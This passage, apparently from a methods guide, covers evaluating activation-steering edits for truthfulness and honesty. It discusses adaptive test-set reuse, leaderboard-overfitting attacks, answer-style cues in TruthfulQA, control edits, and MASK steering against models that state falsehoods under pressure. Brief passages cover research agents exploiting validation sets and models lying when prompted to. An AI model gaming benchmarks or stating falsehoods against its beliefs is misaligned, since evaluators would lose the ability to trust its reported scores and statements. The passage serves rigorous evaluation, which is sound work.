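With all 817 TruthfulQA questions and 100 submissions, this is $(11.3/817)^{1/3} \approx 0.24$, or 24 points, ignoring constant factors. Blum and Hardt also give an explicit inequality. With the best step size for these numbers, about 11 points, the inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that the published best is within about 35 points of the true best. No algorithm could do better than order $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$, which is 7.5 points here, again ignoring constant factors.

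An 11-point step would hide most of the differences between recent edits. Blum and Hardt also offer a version that computes the step from the submissions. It compares the new submission with the best so far on each question and publishes the new score if the average improvement exceeds one standard error. If two edits get different marks on a fifth of the 817 questions, the step is about 1.6 points. On real submissions to a Kaggle competition, the resulting leaderboard was almost the same as the official one. Under a boosting attack with 4,000 public labels, its error stayed about as small as the error expected from picking the best of the same number of random submissions.

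This version has no guarantee if the developer adapts to the answers. Blum and Hardt describe the test as mainly a rule of thumb, roughly at the 15% significance level, with no correction for repeated use. This version is still a sensible default for a custodian who can't accept an 11-point step.

A developer with several accounts can get more information from the Ladder, because each account has its own best score. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the sample size sufficient for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. If ten teams share what they learn about a hidden set, the custodian should count them as one developer. As another solution, Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard instead of one for each team.

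### Edits judged on several criteria

The Ladder works because edits can set only a limited number of clear records on a single score. An activation edit usually has to meet several criteria, which include making answers more truthful, keeping them informative and avoiding side effects such as worse arithmetic. If a custodian publishes the best results under each possible weighting of these criteria, many more edits can set a record.

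*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) analyzes how large a test set must be when feedback covers several criteria. A developer submits $k$ models one after another, and at each step someone asks for the best score so far under a chosen weighting of $d$ criteria. For any fixed $d$, the test set needed for a given accuracy grows as $\log k$, as it does for a single score. Once $d$ reaches a constant times $\log k$, the test set must grow as $\sqrt{k}$, the same rate as for answering every adaptive query. Between these two cases, the required size grows exponentially with $d$.

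Suppose three edits score 90%, 60% and 10% on truthfulness, and 10%, 60% and 90% on informativeness. With equal weights, the first edit scores 50%, the second sets a record of 60%, and the third scores 50%, which changes nothing. If users can choose the weights, the third edit also sets a record, because it leads by 30 points on informativeness alone. Each new record gives the developer more information about the hidden questions.

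Allouah and Duchi measure this with frontier capacity, the length of the longest possible series of models in which each new one wins by a set margin under some permitted weighting of the criteria. If users can look at only one criterion at a time, the capacity is $1 + d\lfloor 1/\gamma \rfloor$ for $d$ criteria and a margin $\gamma$. A 5-point margin gives 21 models for one criterion and 61 for three. If users can combine the criteria freely, the capacity can grow exponentially with $d$.

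They also attacked four snapshots of real language-model benchmarks. Each submission was a router, a random rule that sent each prompt to one of two existing models. After up to 32,768 submissions, the attacker combined the routers that had done well into a final router by majority vote. With single-score feedback, the attacker saw only new records in the overall score. With multi-criteria feedback, the attacker saw a router's task scores unless an earlier submission had matched or beaten that router on every task.

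| Benchmark | False winners, several criteria | False winners, single score |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | 95.2% | 48.5% |

A false winner here is a final router that ranked first on the questions the attacker had queried but not on held-out ones. In 250 trials on each benchmark, no final router ranked first on the held-out questions. Requiring a clear margin reduced false winners much more for the single score than for several criteria. With a half-point margin on HELM Capabilities, the false-winner rate fell to 8.4% for the single score but only to 66.8% for several criteria.

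These were deliberate attacks with thousands of submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. Three criteria are few enough for the logarithmic rate to apply. The danger is greater if a custodian publishes separate scores for all 38 of TruthfulQA's categories, because 38 is far more than the logarithm of, say, 100 submissions, which is 4.6. Naming the winner without its score doesn't fully solve the problem, because Allouah and Duchi prove that the square-root rate still applies when there are enough criteria.

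The custodian can avoid most of this by combining the criteria into one rule before the first submission. For example, an edit could pass if it beats the current one by at least 8 points on truthfulness and loses no more than 3 points on informativeness and 2 on arithmetic. The developer learns only whether the edit passed, not which condition it failed. For a single score, the share of answers that are both truthful and informative is a better choice than the product True\*Info. The product isn't an average of marks on individual questions, so the guarantees above don't apply to it directly.

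### Pass-or-fail answers

Answering each query with only pass or fail limits what a developer learns, without adding noise. If the developer submits five edits, the four answers before the fifth edit can form only 16 sequences. Each sequence leads to one edit, assuming that the developer has no other access to the hidden questions. Over all five rounds, the developer could have submitted at most $1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31$ different edits, so the hidden set only needs to score those 31 accurately. Dwork and colleagues use this argument in *SparseValidate*, their second algorithm.

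The table compares this with the other options for five edits and 400 hidden questions. The last column gives the largest error that each bound allows with 95% confidence. For the Ladder, it is the error in the best score, using the most favourable step size.

| What the developer receives | Largest error |
|---|---|
| All five scores, for edits fixed beforehand | 8.1 points |
| Pass or fail after each edit | 9.4 points |
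| A score for each edit on its own 80 questions | 18.2 points |
| The exact score after each edit, on all 400 questions | 18.6 points |
| The Ladder's published best score | 39 points |
| Thresholdout's answer, with a budget of one | 480 points |

In the pass-or-fail row, the error applies to the hidden scores, which the custodian withholds until the end. Adaptive development then adds only 1.3 points to the error compared with fixing all five edits beforehand. The exact scores also do far better than Thresholdout here, because five scores can take only a limited number of values. Thresholdout suits cases where the hidden set and the number of queries are both very large, which makes counting every possible sequence impractical.

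*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) turns the same idea into a procedure for AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves. The method, REUSE, tests a new version against the current one on a fixed hidden set and returns only whether to adopt it. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, every adopted version is a real improvement over the one it replaced.

For each comparison, REUSE looks only at questions on which the two versions get different marks. If the new version is no better, it should win at most half of these on average, so the number of wins gives an exact sign test. The test becomes stricter as the search goes on. When the developer submits one candidate per round, the comparison in round $t$ after $p$ earlier adoptions may use up an error probability of

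$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)(p+1)(p+2)\binom{t-1}{p}}.$$

The binomial term counts the ways $p$ adoptions could have fallen among the earlier rounds. The other factors keep the total over all rounds below $\alpha$. Half of each share can go to the sign test and half to a lower bound on the size of the improvement, which the custodian also keeps hidden.

Suppose the current edit and a new one get different marks on 80 of the 400 hidden questions, and $\alpha$ is 5%. In the first round, the new edit has to win at least 52 of the 80, a net gain of 24 questions or 6 points. In the fifth round, after one adoption, it needs 59 wins, a net gain of 9.5 points. Sun and colleagues also give a formula for the smallest true improvement that the test can reliably detect,

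$$\Delta_{\min} = \sqrt{\frac{2d\,\ln(2/\delta_{t,p})}{n}},$$

where $d$ is now the share of questions on which the two versions differ. For these two rounds it gives 7.1 and 10.1 points. By the 20th round, after two adoptions, it gives 13.2. A hidden set of 400 questions can therefore confirm large improvements but not the two- or three-point differences between many recent methods.

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a classification task, with a language model proposing up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds. Every change adopted with REUSE was a real improvement, whereas up to 20.7% of those adopted with other methods were not. The final system with REUSE was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative. However, the smallest hidden set had 2,000 examples, five times as many as in the example above.

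### Whether the guarantees are too pessimistic

A worst-case bound has to hold even when a developer is trying to overfit. Most developers aren't, and ordinary test-set reuse has done little damage to image benchmarks and Kaggle competitions. A bound of 480 points, or even 9, may therefore be a poor guide to the risk for a team that tries a few sensible edits.

*Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2019) supports much of this objection. It reports that the published bounds often did worse than simply splitting the data and using a fresh part for each query. Even the paper's own improved bounds beat splitting only for very large datasets and many queries.

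Loose mathematics explains only part of the pessimism. For a simpler algorithm that adds Gaussian noise to every answer, they found a query strategy whose error came within a factor of 2.5 of their bound, even with 50,000 queries on 5,000 samples. For Thresholdout, the gap between the bound and the worst error they could produce was much larger. Its real performance on 400 questions is therefore probably far better than 480 points suggests, but the theorem alone doesn't show how much better.

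Their alternative, *Guess and Check*, adjusts to how much the developer actually overfits. The developer uses any method to estimate a score and its margin of error, then submits both. The custodian checks the estimate against the hidden set. If the hidden score is close enough, the custodian returns only the estimate and its margin. If not, the custodian releases a rounded hidden score, and later checks become stricter.

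With 400 hidden questions, 95% overall confidence and a simple version of the check, the first hidden score is uncertain by 7.7 points, so an estimate with a margin of 10 points passes if it is within 2.3 points of that score. By the fifth query, with no failures, the uncertainty has grown to 9.9 points, and an estimate with the same margin must match the hidden score almost exactly to pass. The resulting bound is similar to the pass-or-fail bound and much more useful than Thresholdout's, but still too coarse for small gains.

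Another reason for optimism is that many edits are simple to describe. An edit specified by a handful of choices can hold little information about particular questions, while one with thousands of separately tuned numbers can hold much more. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) applies this idea to AI research agents, using compression to explain why ordinary benchmark reuse often does little harm and to test for exploitation of a validation set.

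The objection is therefore a good reason not to dismiss a result just because its worst-case bound is wide, but a weaker reason to give out exact scores freely. Experience with image benchmarks and Kaggle comes mostly from human developers and single scores, and Allouah and Duchi's results show that the usual explanation for that experience may fail when there are several criteria. Research agents can also submit far more edits than people do. Coarse answers put almost no burden on the custodian, so it makes sense to use them even if most developers would have behaved well without them.

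### An arrangement for 800 new questions

A custodian with 800 new questions could use 400 to give pass-or-fail results during development and reserve the other 400 for the final score. Near-copies of a question should all go in the same half. The custodian has to hide the questions as well as the answers. Withholding only the labels, as competition organisers often do, would let a developer look up the truth about broken mirrors or watermelon seeds. The developer should therefore submit the edited model, and the custodian should generate and mark its answers.

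The custodian fixes the passing rule and the number of queries before the first submission. A reasonable budget is 20 edits or three passes, whichever comes first. By the same count of possible answer sequences as before, every hidden score is then within 11.7 points of its true value with 95% confidence, compared with 9.1 points for 20 edits fixed beforehand. Submissions from collaborators and automated agents count toward the same budget.

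Submitting edits in batches also reduces the risk. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* that the error depends strongly on the number of rounds in which new queries can depend on earlier answers. A developer who submits ten edits together and waits for all ten answers uses only one round. In the paper's example with 400 initial queries and one final query based on their results, splitting the data between the two rounds gave lower error than either Thresholdout or Gaussian noise. Noise worked better when the analysis had 400 rounds.

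When development ends, the developer names one edit, and the custodian runs it once on the 400 unopened questions to get the score to publish. No earlier answer depended on these questions, so the ordinary formula for standard error applies again and gives 2.4 points at 35% accuracy. The custodian can then use them for pass-or-fail answers in the next project, but has to write new ones for that project's final test.

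## Answer-style cues, control edits and tests on other data

New questions protect a test only if they don't repeat the faults of the old ones. If true answers throughout a benchmark tend to differ in style from false ones, an edit fitted to that difference can raise scores however the questions are split, and even on a hidden set written in the same style. This isn't strictly leakage, because the edit uses no information about the particular test questions. The score correctly predicts how the edit will do on more questions of the same kind, but it's a mistake to read the gain as a gain in truthfulness.

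A difference of means absorbs style in a simple way. Suppose a cue, such as opening with "No", appears in a share $p_T$ of true answers and a share $p_F$ of false ones, and adds the vector $s$ to an answer's activation. If truth itself makes a difference of $t$, the steering direction is on average

$$\theta = t + (p_T - p_F)\,s.$$

Adding more answers reduces the noise from individual answers but does not shrink the term in $s$. Namjoo and colleagues found that in TruthfulQA's binary-choice version, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones, so the coefficient of $s$ is 0.19. If an opening negation moves activations about five times as far as truth does, it contributes about as much to the direction as truth does.

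### What the answers give away

A rule that picks whichever answer opens with a negation, and guesses when both or neither do, would get about 60% of the pairs right without using the question, assuming the cue appears independently in the two answers. Namjoo and colleagues did better in September 2026 with a classifier that uses six features of an answer: the number of negation words, whether it opens with one, the rate of hedging words, the number of words, the average word length, and the share of words that are distinct. The classifier sorted true from false answers with 68.9% accuracy and an AUC of 0.715. Negation mattered most, as removing the count of negation words cut accuracy to 62.5%, and removing both negation features cut the AUC to 0.592.

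Negation arguably belongs in truthful answers to TruthfulQA, because the benchmark asks about misconceptions and the truthful reply to a misconception is often a denial, as Namjoo and colleagues point out. A more sceptical model will repeat fewer myths, but it may also deny things that are true, and TruthfulQA has too few questions about surprising truths to detect this. A tester can write 50 questions whose surprising answer is yes (such as whether honey can stay edible for decades) and check that the edited model doesn't start answering no.

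Larger classifiers can score higher. Namjoo and colleagues cite 2025 work in which Nikhil Chandak and others fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to choose between the two answers without seeing the question, and it reached 83%. That figure reflects knowledge as well as style, because a model that sees "Napoleon was unusually short" beside "Napoleon was of average height" may know which is true even without the question. The 68.9% is the better measure of style alone because it comes from six counts of words and letters, which contain no such knowledge.

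The older multiple-choice format had a different fault. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025), by Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja, showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on it with the question hidden. The tree first discards any option that implies another, since only one option can be correct. For example, if one option says that a song is about smoking weed and another says that it is about smoking marijuana, both must be wrong. The tree then picks the odd one out. A working version that used Gemini to apply both tricks got about two-thirds of 256 questions right, compared with 22% expected from guessing.

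These tricks only work when a model sees all the options together. ITI and TruthX were scored on the probability of each option separately, so they could not have used the tricks at test time. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* offers evidence that the extra options revealed little about the correct answer, but that evidence came from unedited models. An edit fitted on hundreds of the benchmark's own answers could easily have learned patterns in how they are written.

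Namjoo and colleagues tried to repair the binary-choice version by removing the pairs with the strongest cues. Their algorithm scores each pair by how strongly its two answers differ in the direction the classifier relies on, removes the highest-scoring pair, refits the classifier, and repeats until the cross-validated AUC is at most 0.53. It then puts back any pair that doesn't push the AUC over that limit. Without refitting, removing pairs in a fixed order never got the AUC below 0.58. The pruned set has 476 pairs, an AUC of 0.528 and an accuracy of 52.2%.

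The algorithm chose those 476 pairs for their low AUC, so 0.528 slightly understates how well the six features separate the answers, and other features may still separate them. Namjoo and colleagues claim only that a low AUC limits what these six features can reveal. The 14 models ranked much the same on the pruned set as on the full set (rank correlation 0.915), though random subsets of the same size matched the full set's ranking slightly better on average.

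For someone testing an edit, the list of removed pairs is as useful as the list of kept ones, because existing results can be scored separately on each without new model runs. Suppose an edit gains 9 points over all 790 pairs, but 4 points on the 476 kept pairs and 16 on the 314 removed ones. Most of the gain then comes from questions where style points to the right answer. This doesn't prove that the edit relies on style, since the removed questions may also differ in topic or difficulty, but a gain of 9 points on both parts would be much more reassuring.

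Namjoo and colleagues ran a harsher test that reverses the style. They had a language model write 131 new answer pairs on the same kinds of misconception, with a false answer that is long, hedged and negated and a true answer that is a bare positive statement. A second model and then a person checked the facts. For comparison, the researchers also made 131 pairs on neutral topics with no instructions about style. They trained nine classifiers on TruthfulQA, each using the hidden states of an existing model.

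| Classifier built on | Ordinary style, trained on all 790 pairs | Reversed style, trained on all 790 pairs | Reversed style, trained on the pruned 476 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.4% | 26.7% | 45.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 64.1% | 42.7% | 63.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 61.1% | 43.5% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61.1% | 58.8% | 57.3% |

Five of the nine classifiers scored below 50% on the reversed pairs, so they relied more on style than on facts. Training on the pruned set improved eight of the nine, and the gain was statistically significant for five. Training on 476 random pairs brought no such improvement. Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 50% even after pruning, which suggests that the pruned set still contains usable cues.

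These classifiers were not used to steer a model. But ITI ranks attention heads using linear probes on the same benchmark's answers, and this ranking may well favor heads that detect "No". The two sets of 131 pairs are public, so a developer can test a finished edit on both. At 50% accuracy, the standard error on each set is about 4 points, which is small enough to detect heavy reliance on style but too large to detect slight reliance.

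### Five control edits

A control edit goes through the same steps as the real one but lacks the ingredient that is supposed to make it work. Five are worth running on an edit for truthfulness. (The last is a prompt, but it plays the same part.)

| Control | How to make it | If it gains as much as the real edit |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | Keep the heads and the size of the push, and draw the vector at random | Any disturbance of that size raises the score |
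| Random heads | Keep the method and draw the heads at random | The ranking of heads adds nothing |
| Shuffled labels | Rerun the whole procedure after mixing up which answers are true | The procedure gains without any information about truth |
| Style-only direction | Compute it from answers that differ in wording but not in truth | Style alone can produce the gain |
| Tuned prompt | Use the same development questions and the same number of trials | A prompt would do as well |

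In Li and colleagues' comparison, a random direction raised LLaMA-7B's True\*Info by only 0.7 points, but it also barely changed the model. Its KL divergence, which measures how far an edit moves the model's next-word probabilities, was 0.02, compared with 0.27 for the difference-of-means direction at the same strength of 20. A fairer control would strengthen the random edit until both edits change the model equally, and then compare the scores.

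TruthX passed a similar test. Zhang and colleagues replaced its direction with random ones and got an average MC1 of 35.04% over five runs, about three questions more than the unedited model's 34.64%. The real direction gave 54.22%, and its opposite gave 15.54%. The particular direction clearly matters, but neither test shows whether it represents truth or style. A random vector in a space of 1,024 dimensions is also nearly perpendicular to any given style direction, and if an edit makes a model say "No" more often, reversing it would make the model say "No" less often.

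Zhang and colleagues trained TruthX only on activations at words that occur in both the true and the false answer, so that differences in vocabulary would interfere less. When they used all the words instead, MC1 dropped to 41.62%. Restricting training to shared words controls for style only partly, because a word's activation also reflects the words before it. For example, "sleep" has a different activation after "No, people cannot learn in their" than after "People can learn languages in their".

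Random-head controls need care, as Wang and Veitch's comparison shows. With ITI's own directions, ITI's chosen heads easily beat 16 random sets of heads. They did not do so in written answers when Wang and Veitch trained each edit directly to make the model prefer true answers. This is probably because ITI uses the same activations to rank heads and to compute their directions, so a head with a poor probe also gets a noisy direction. Swapping the heads alone therefore can't separate the effect of the choice of heads from the effect of their directions.

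If randomly chosen heads work as well as the ranked ones, a developer can drop the ranking step, which removes one way for labels to enter the edit. The result should also make the developer more suspicious that the edit relies on answer style. If training can produce the desired answers from almost any part of the model, the edit's success is not evidence that it has found where the model represents truth.

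A shuffled-label control tests the whole pipeline, including the ranking of heads and the choice of strength. The developer shuffles the true and false labels among the answers to each question, then runs the pipeline as usual. Shuffling within questions keeps the wording of each question balanced between the two classes, as in the real data.

The shuffle has to be complete. If a share $q$ of the answer pairs have their labels swapped, the expected difference of means is

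$$(1-q)\,\theta - q\,\theta = (1-2q)\,\theta,$$

which still points the same way until $q$ reaches one half. Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, observed nearly this. They swapped labels in training sets of 800 pairs for six behaviours, such as power-seeking, and tested on 200 others. The direction hardly turned but became shorter, and steering generally held up until they had swapped more than about 20% of the pairs. ITI rescales its direction to length one, so it would be even less sensitive. An edit that survives a 20% shuffle has therefore passed no test at all.

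A fully shuffled direction is also a better control than a random vector because it comes from real activations and tends to point where those activations vary most. For example, in a head with 128 dimensions, where eight have a variance of 16 and the rest a variance of 1, the standard deviation is typically about 1.4 along a random direction and about 3.0 along a shuffled one. ITI multiplies its push by this standard deviation, so the shuffled edit moves activations about twice as far at the same strength. A difference like this may explain why Li and colleagues' random direction disturbed the model so little.

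A single shuffle of the labels can score well by luck. If $b$ of $m$ shuffles score at least as high as the real edit, the p-value is $(1+b)/(1+m)$, so at least 19 shuffles are needed to reach 0.05. Running 19 shuffles at one fixed strength requires 15,523 written answers. Shuffling breaks the labels' link to style as well as to truth, so an edit that has learned only style will still beat every shuffle.

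The simplest style-only control edit uses a few hundred undisputed facts, each worded in two true ways, such as "Whales are mammals" and "No, whales are not fish". The difference between the average activations of the two wordings estimates the style direction $s$. The developer tunes the strength of the style edit as carefully as that of the real edit and scores both edits on TruthfulQA. If the real edit gains 12 points and the style edit gains 8, a large part of the 12-point gain could come from style.

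Pairs with reversed style allow a more precise correction. Write $g$ for the difference $p_T - p_F$ in TruthfulQA and $g'$ for the size of the opposite difference in the reversed set. The two sets then give the directions $\theta = t + g s$ and $\theta' = t - g' s$, and a weighted average removes the style:

$$t = \frac{g'\,\theta + g\,\theta'}{g + g'}.$$

With $g = 0.19$ and $g' = 1$, the weights are 0.84 and 0.16, so even a small reversed set adds little noise. The correction is exact only if there is one cue and it has the same effect in both sets. With several cues, the weights that remove one may leave some of another. Pairs used this way become development questions, so the developer needs different ones for the test.

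On LLaMA-7B, few-shot prompting beat ITI when both used 5% of the TruthfulQA questions. A Google DeepMind team found the reverse on the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash. The team trained steering vectors on 256 TruthfulQA questions, kept 256 for validation and 304 for testing, and gave the prompting baseline the same 256 training questions as worked examples. The vectors raised multiple-choice accuracy by 16 points, while the examples raised it by 4.

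After Google updated the models, the vectors were as effective as before, raising accuracy on held-out questions from 75% to 92.6%, but putting 256 examples in the prompt now gave 95%. The team also confirmed, through blind ratings of paired answers, that the vectors made freely written answers slightly worse. The project ended there, although the accuracy gain alone would have made it look like a success.

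Earlier in the same project, on the first version, a single training step on one question raised TruthfulQA accuracy by 10.5 points. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and by 1.0 on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. One question can't teach a model the facts behind hundreds of others. It could make the model more careful in general, but it could equally show the model what a correct TruthfulQA answer looks like. The team came to suspect that the vectors might be picking up simple patterns in the dataset.

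Examples in a prompt can also teach style, so a prompt that matches the edit's gain doesn't show where either gain comes from. To test for style, a developer can instruct the unedited model to doubt the premise of every question and open with "No" where that makes sense, without giving it any TruthfulQA answers. If this instruction alone recovers most of the gain, users don't need the edit, and the benchmark is rewarding answer style. For a fair comparison, a team that tried 30 settings of strength and head count should also try about 30 prompts and choose among them on the same development questions.

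### The frozen edit on other questions

A developer can test a finished edit by running it unchanged on other datasets. Li and colleagues did this with ITI on LLaMA-7B, using Natural Questions, TriviaQA and MMLU. They kept the directions, heads and strength from TruthfulQA.

| | Unedited | ITI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 46.6% | 51.3% | 4.7 |
| TriviaQA | 89.6% | 91.1% | 1.5 |
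| MMLU | 35.7% | 40.2% | 4.5 |

None of these gains can come from leaked TruthfulQA answers, unless the datasets share questions. The first two could still come from answer style. Natural Questions and TriviaQA supply only correct answers, so Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the "most plausible sounding but false" alternative and checked which of the two the model assigned a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%, and the unedited model scored 46.6% on Natural Questions, so it assigned GPT-4's false answer the higher probability slightly more than half the time. If the false answers were systematically longer or more fluent than the correct ones, an edit that merely made such wording less probable would raise the score.

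Machine-written false answers can be very easy to spot. Namjoo and colleagues tested their six features on HaluEval QA, where a language model wrote the false answers, and got an AUC of 0.973. The false answers averaged 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3. On MedHallu, a medical benchmark made in a similar way, the AUC was 0.821. Anyone who adds GPT-4's false options to a dataset should run the same six-feature check before using it. MMLU comes with its own wrong options, so the 4.5-point gain there is the best evidence from ITI's three tests on other data, although Li and colleagues suspected that ITI did well on MMLU because its format resembles TruthfulQA's.

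Zhang and colleagues ran a wider set of tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, all multiple-choice. They added FACTOR, which gives the model the start of a passage and checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the correct continuation than to several incorrect ones.

| | Unedited | ITI | TruthX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 54.90% | 57.83% | 59.60% |
| TriviaQA | 66.75% | 65.95% | 66.79% |
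| FACTOR, news | 64.67% | 53.28% | 65.83% |
| FACTOR, expert | 64.83% | 51.69% | 65.25% |
| FACTOR, wiki | 56.95% | 43.82% | 57.18% |

TruthX's gain of almost 20 points on TruthfulQA's MC1 shrinks to 4.7 on Natural Questions and to between 0.04 and 1.2 on the other four datasets. The edit does no harm there, but it brings little of the benefit seen on TruthfulQA. Zhang and colleagues explain that TruthX cannot supply facts the model never learned. On TruthfulQA, a model may answer falsely even though it knows the truth, whereas a wrong answer to an obscure trivia question usually means the model doesn't know the fact. A small gain on trivia therefore doesn't show that the TruthfulQA gain was false. New questions about other misconceptions, with true and false answers in matching styles, would be a more direct test.

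ITI lost 11 to 13 points on FACTOR. These figures come from likenneth's released checkpoint, already a weak baseline on TruthfulQA, so they may not hold for ITI in general. General damage to the model's language ability could explain the drop better than a loss of truthfulness. Li and colleagues found such damage on LLaMA-7B, where ITI raised cross-entropy on ordinary web text from 2.16 to 2.48. This raised perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words, from 8.7 to 11.9. FACTOR tests continuations of running text rather than answers to questions, so an edit computed only from such answers may do the most harm there.

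Scores from different papers are hard to compare on these datasets, as they are on TruthfulQA. The older LLaMA-7B scored 89.6% on TriviaQA in Li and colleagues' test, 23 points above Llama-2-7B-Chat in Zhang and colleagues' test, so the options or the scoring must have differed. Only comparisons between edited and unedited models in the same table are very informative.

Transfer results also need checking by hand. The Gemini team at first believed that their vectors generalised, because accuracy on one part of HaluEval rose from 25% to 56%. They later found that they had reversed the labels, so every correct answer was marked wrong. With the labels corrected, the vectors at best left the score unchanged. A starting score of 25% on a yes-or-no task is a warning sign, since guessing would score about 50%.

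### Honesty under pressure

Everything so far concerns truthfulness. For honesty, the most relevant results are from Góral and colleagues (December 2025), who steered seven open models on MASK. They derived the steering directions from pairs of prompts telling each model to act as if it were honest or dishonest, and not from MASK. At each layer, they recorded the difference in activations between the paired prompts and used the main axis along which these differences vary.

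Their contribution is the way they spread the push over the layers. At layer $l$ the strength is

$$\alpha_l = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(l-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which peaks at layer $\mu$ and fades over a width $\sigma$. On the same quarter of MASK that they used to tune the peak and width, they also chose the layer and strength of a simpler edit that pushes at one layer only.

| Model | Unedited | One layer | Spread over layers |
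|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8 | 33.3 | 38.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.1 | 31.4 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 14.0 | 29.3 | 31.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.2 | 28.2 | 34.7 |

The spread edit raised honesty on all seven models, by 6.5 to 17.2 points. Its lead over single-layer steering is less certain, because the best single-layer setting on Llama-3.1-8B used a strength of 2, the highest in the plotted search, and a higher strength might have done better.

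Góral and colleagues also ran a control that few others have tried. They kept the total push the same but distributed it over the layers at random, evenly, or in a block around the best single layer. On Llama-3.1-8B these versions scored 27.6, 24.3 and 11.9, against 38.0 for the smooth curve. On Qwen2.5-7B they scored 29.8, 31.2 and 23.9, against 33.9. The shape matters, but so does the tuning, since an even spread has no peak or width to adjust. All the versions push along the honesty direction, so a random direction with the same smooth curve is still needed to rule out a gain from disturbance alone. A prompt that tells the model to act honestly is also needed as a control, because the direction came from such a prompt.

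An edit can also raise a model's MASK score without making the model more honest, because MASK checks whether the model's statement matches its belief, and an edit can change either. Suppose a model believes that a company's drug failed its trial but claims that the drug worked when asked to write publicity. An edit that makes the model admit the failure has made it more honest. If the edit instead makes the model say that the drug worked even when answering the neutral question used to measure its belief, the statement and belief now match, but only because the edit has given the model a false belief. Testers can detect this by measuring belief in the unedited model or by reporting accuracy alongside honesty.

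Steering for honesty has since worked on a much larger model. In 2026, developers computed an honesty direction for Llama-3.3-70B from 50 scenarios, each answered under an honest and a malicious system prompt, and chose the layer and strength without using MASK. The edit also made the model worse at ordinary requests, so its honesty scores need to be read alongside its win rate against the unedited model on those requests, where 50% would mean no loss. One version raised the MASK honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2% but won only about 9% of comparisons. A gentler version reached 75.5% on MASK and won about 42%.

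### Why a gain on one model may not carry over

A method can fail on another model even if its original gains didn't come from leakage or answer-style cues. For example, Skifstad and colleagues found that ITI changed scores on newer models by between −2 and +7 points. The broadest evidence about truthfulness comes from *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025), which retested DoLa on ten models. DoLa favours words whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one. It leaves the activations unchanged, so it isn't strictly an activation edit, but developers promote it for the same purpose and tune it on the same benchmark.

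The DoLa paper had reported results only for the first Llama family. Da Silva and colleagues found that DoLa raised MC1 from 26% to 32% on Llama-7B. Pythia-6.9B gained three points, five other models gained nothing, and the remaining three lost between two and five. Each model's result used its best settings, chosen by the same MC1 score that the table reports. Even with this selection bias in its favour, DoLa did not improve most models.

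They also found an error in the original scoring, which had added up raw differences in log-probability without converting them back into probabilities. Because of the error, Llama-7B's MC2 appeared to rise from 41% to 64%, when it had risen only to 52%. The error therefore accounted for about half of the apparent gain, and no way of splitting the questions would have revealed it. The same study tested two kinds of activation edit meant to replace worked examples in a prompt, on up to 36 models and tasks such as finding antonyms. Results again varied widely between models.

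Variation between questions can be just as large. Studies have found that a vector with a good average effect can do nothing on some questions and push others the wrong way. In the thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied what predicts where steering works, using 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences of individual answer pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the positive and negative examples were well separated along the steering vector.

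A developer can check both before scoring any test questions, but should use pairs that were not used to compute the vector. Otherwise, each pair's difference is compared with a mean that includes it, so the two look similar even if the pairs are pure noise. With $n$ pairs of noise, the average cosine between one pair's difference and the mean of all of them is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.16 for 40 pairs.

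Braun also compared seven kinds of training prompt. The resulting vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but worked about equally well, and they tended to succeed or fail on the same behaviours. Two attempts to reproduce an edit may therefore produce quite different vectors, and a low cosine similarity between them isn't evidence that either is wrong. High agreement among pairs doesn't guarantee truthfulness either, because answers that reliably open with "No" would also agree very well with one another.

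## Setting the sample size, freezing the protocol and judging a published gain

A developer can run every check described so far and still mislead readers by deciding, after seeing the test scores, which results to feature. For example, the developer might make MC1 the main result because True\*Info barely moved, or switch to a weaker baseline because the lead over the original one was small. To prevent this, the developer makes these decisions in a fixed order and looks at the test score last.

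1. State the claim, including the model and one main metric.
2. Fix the smallest gain that matters, and calculate how many test questions it takes to detect it.
3. Group related questions and reserve the test questions.
4. Fix the search space, with the same tuning budget for the new edit and every baseline.
5. Develop the edit, and log every score.
6. Freeze the edit, the baselines and the scoring code, and record a hash of each file.
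7. Score everything once on the test questions.
8. Report the result, whatever it is.

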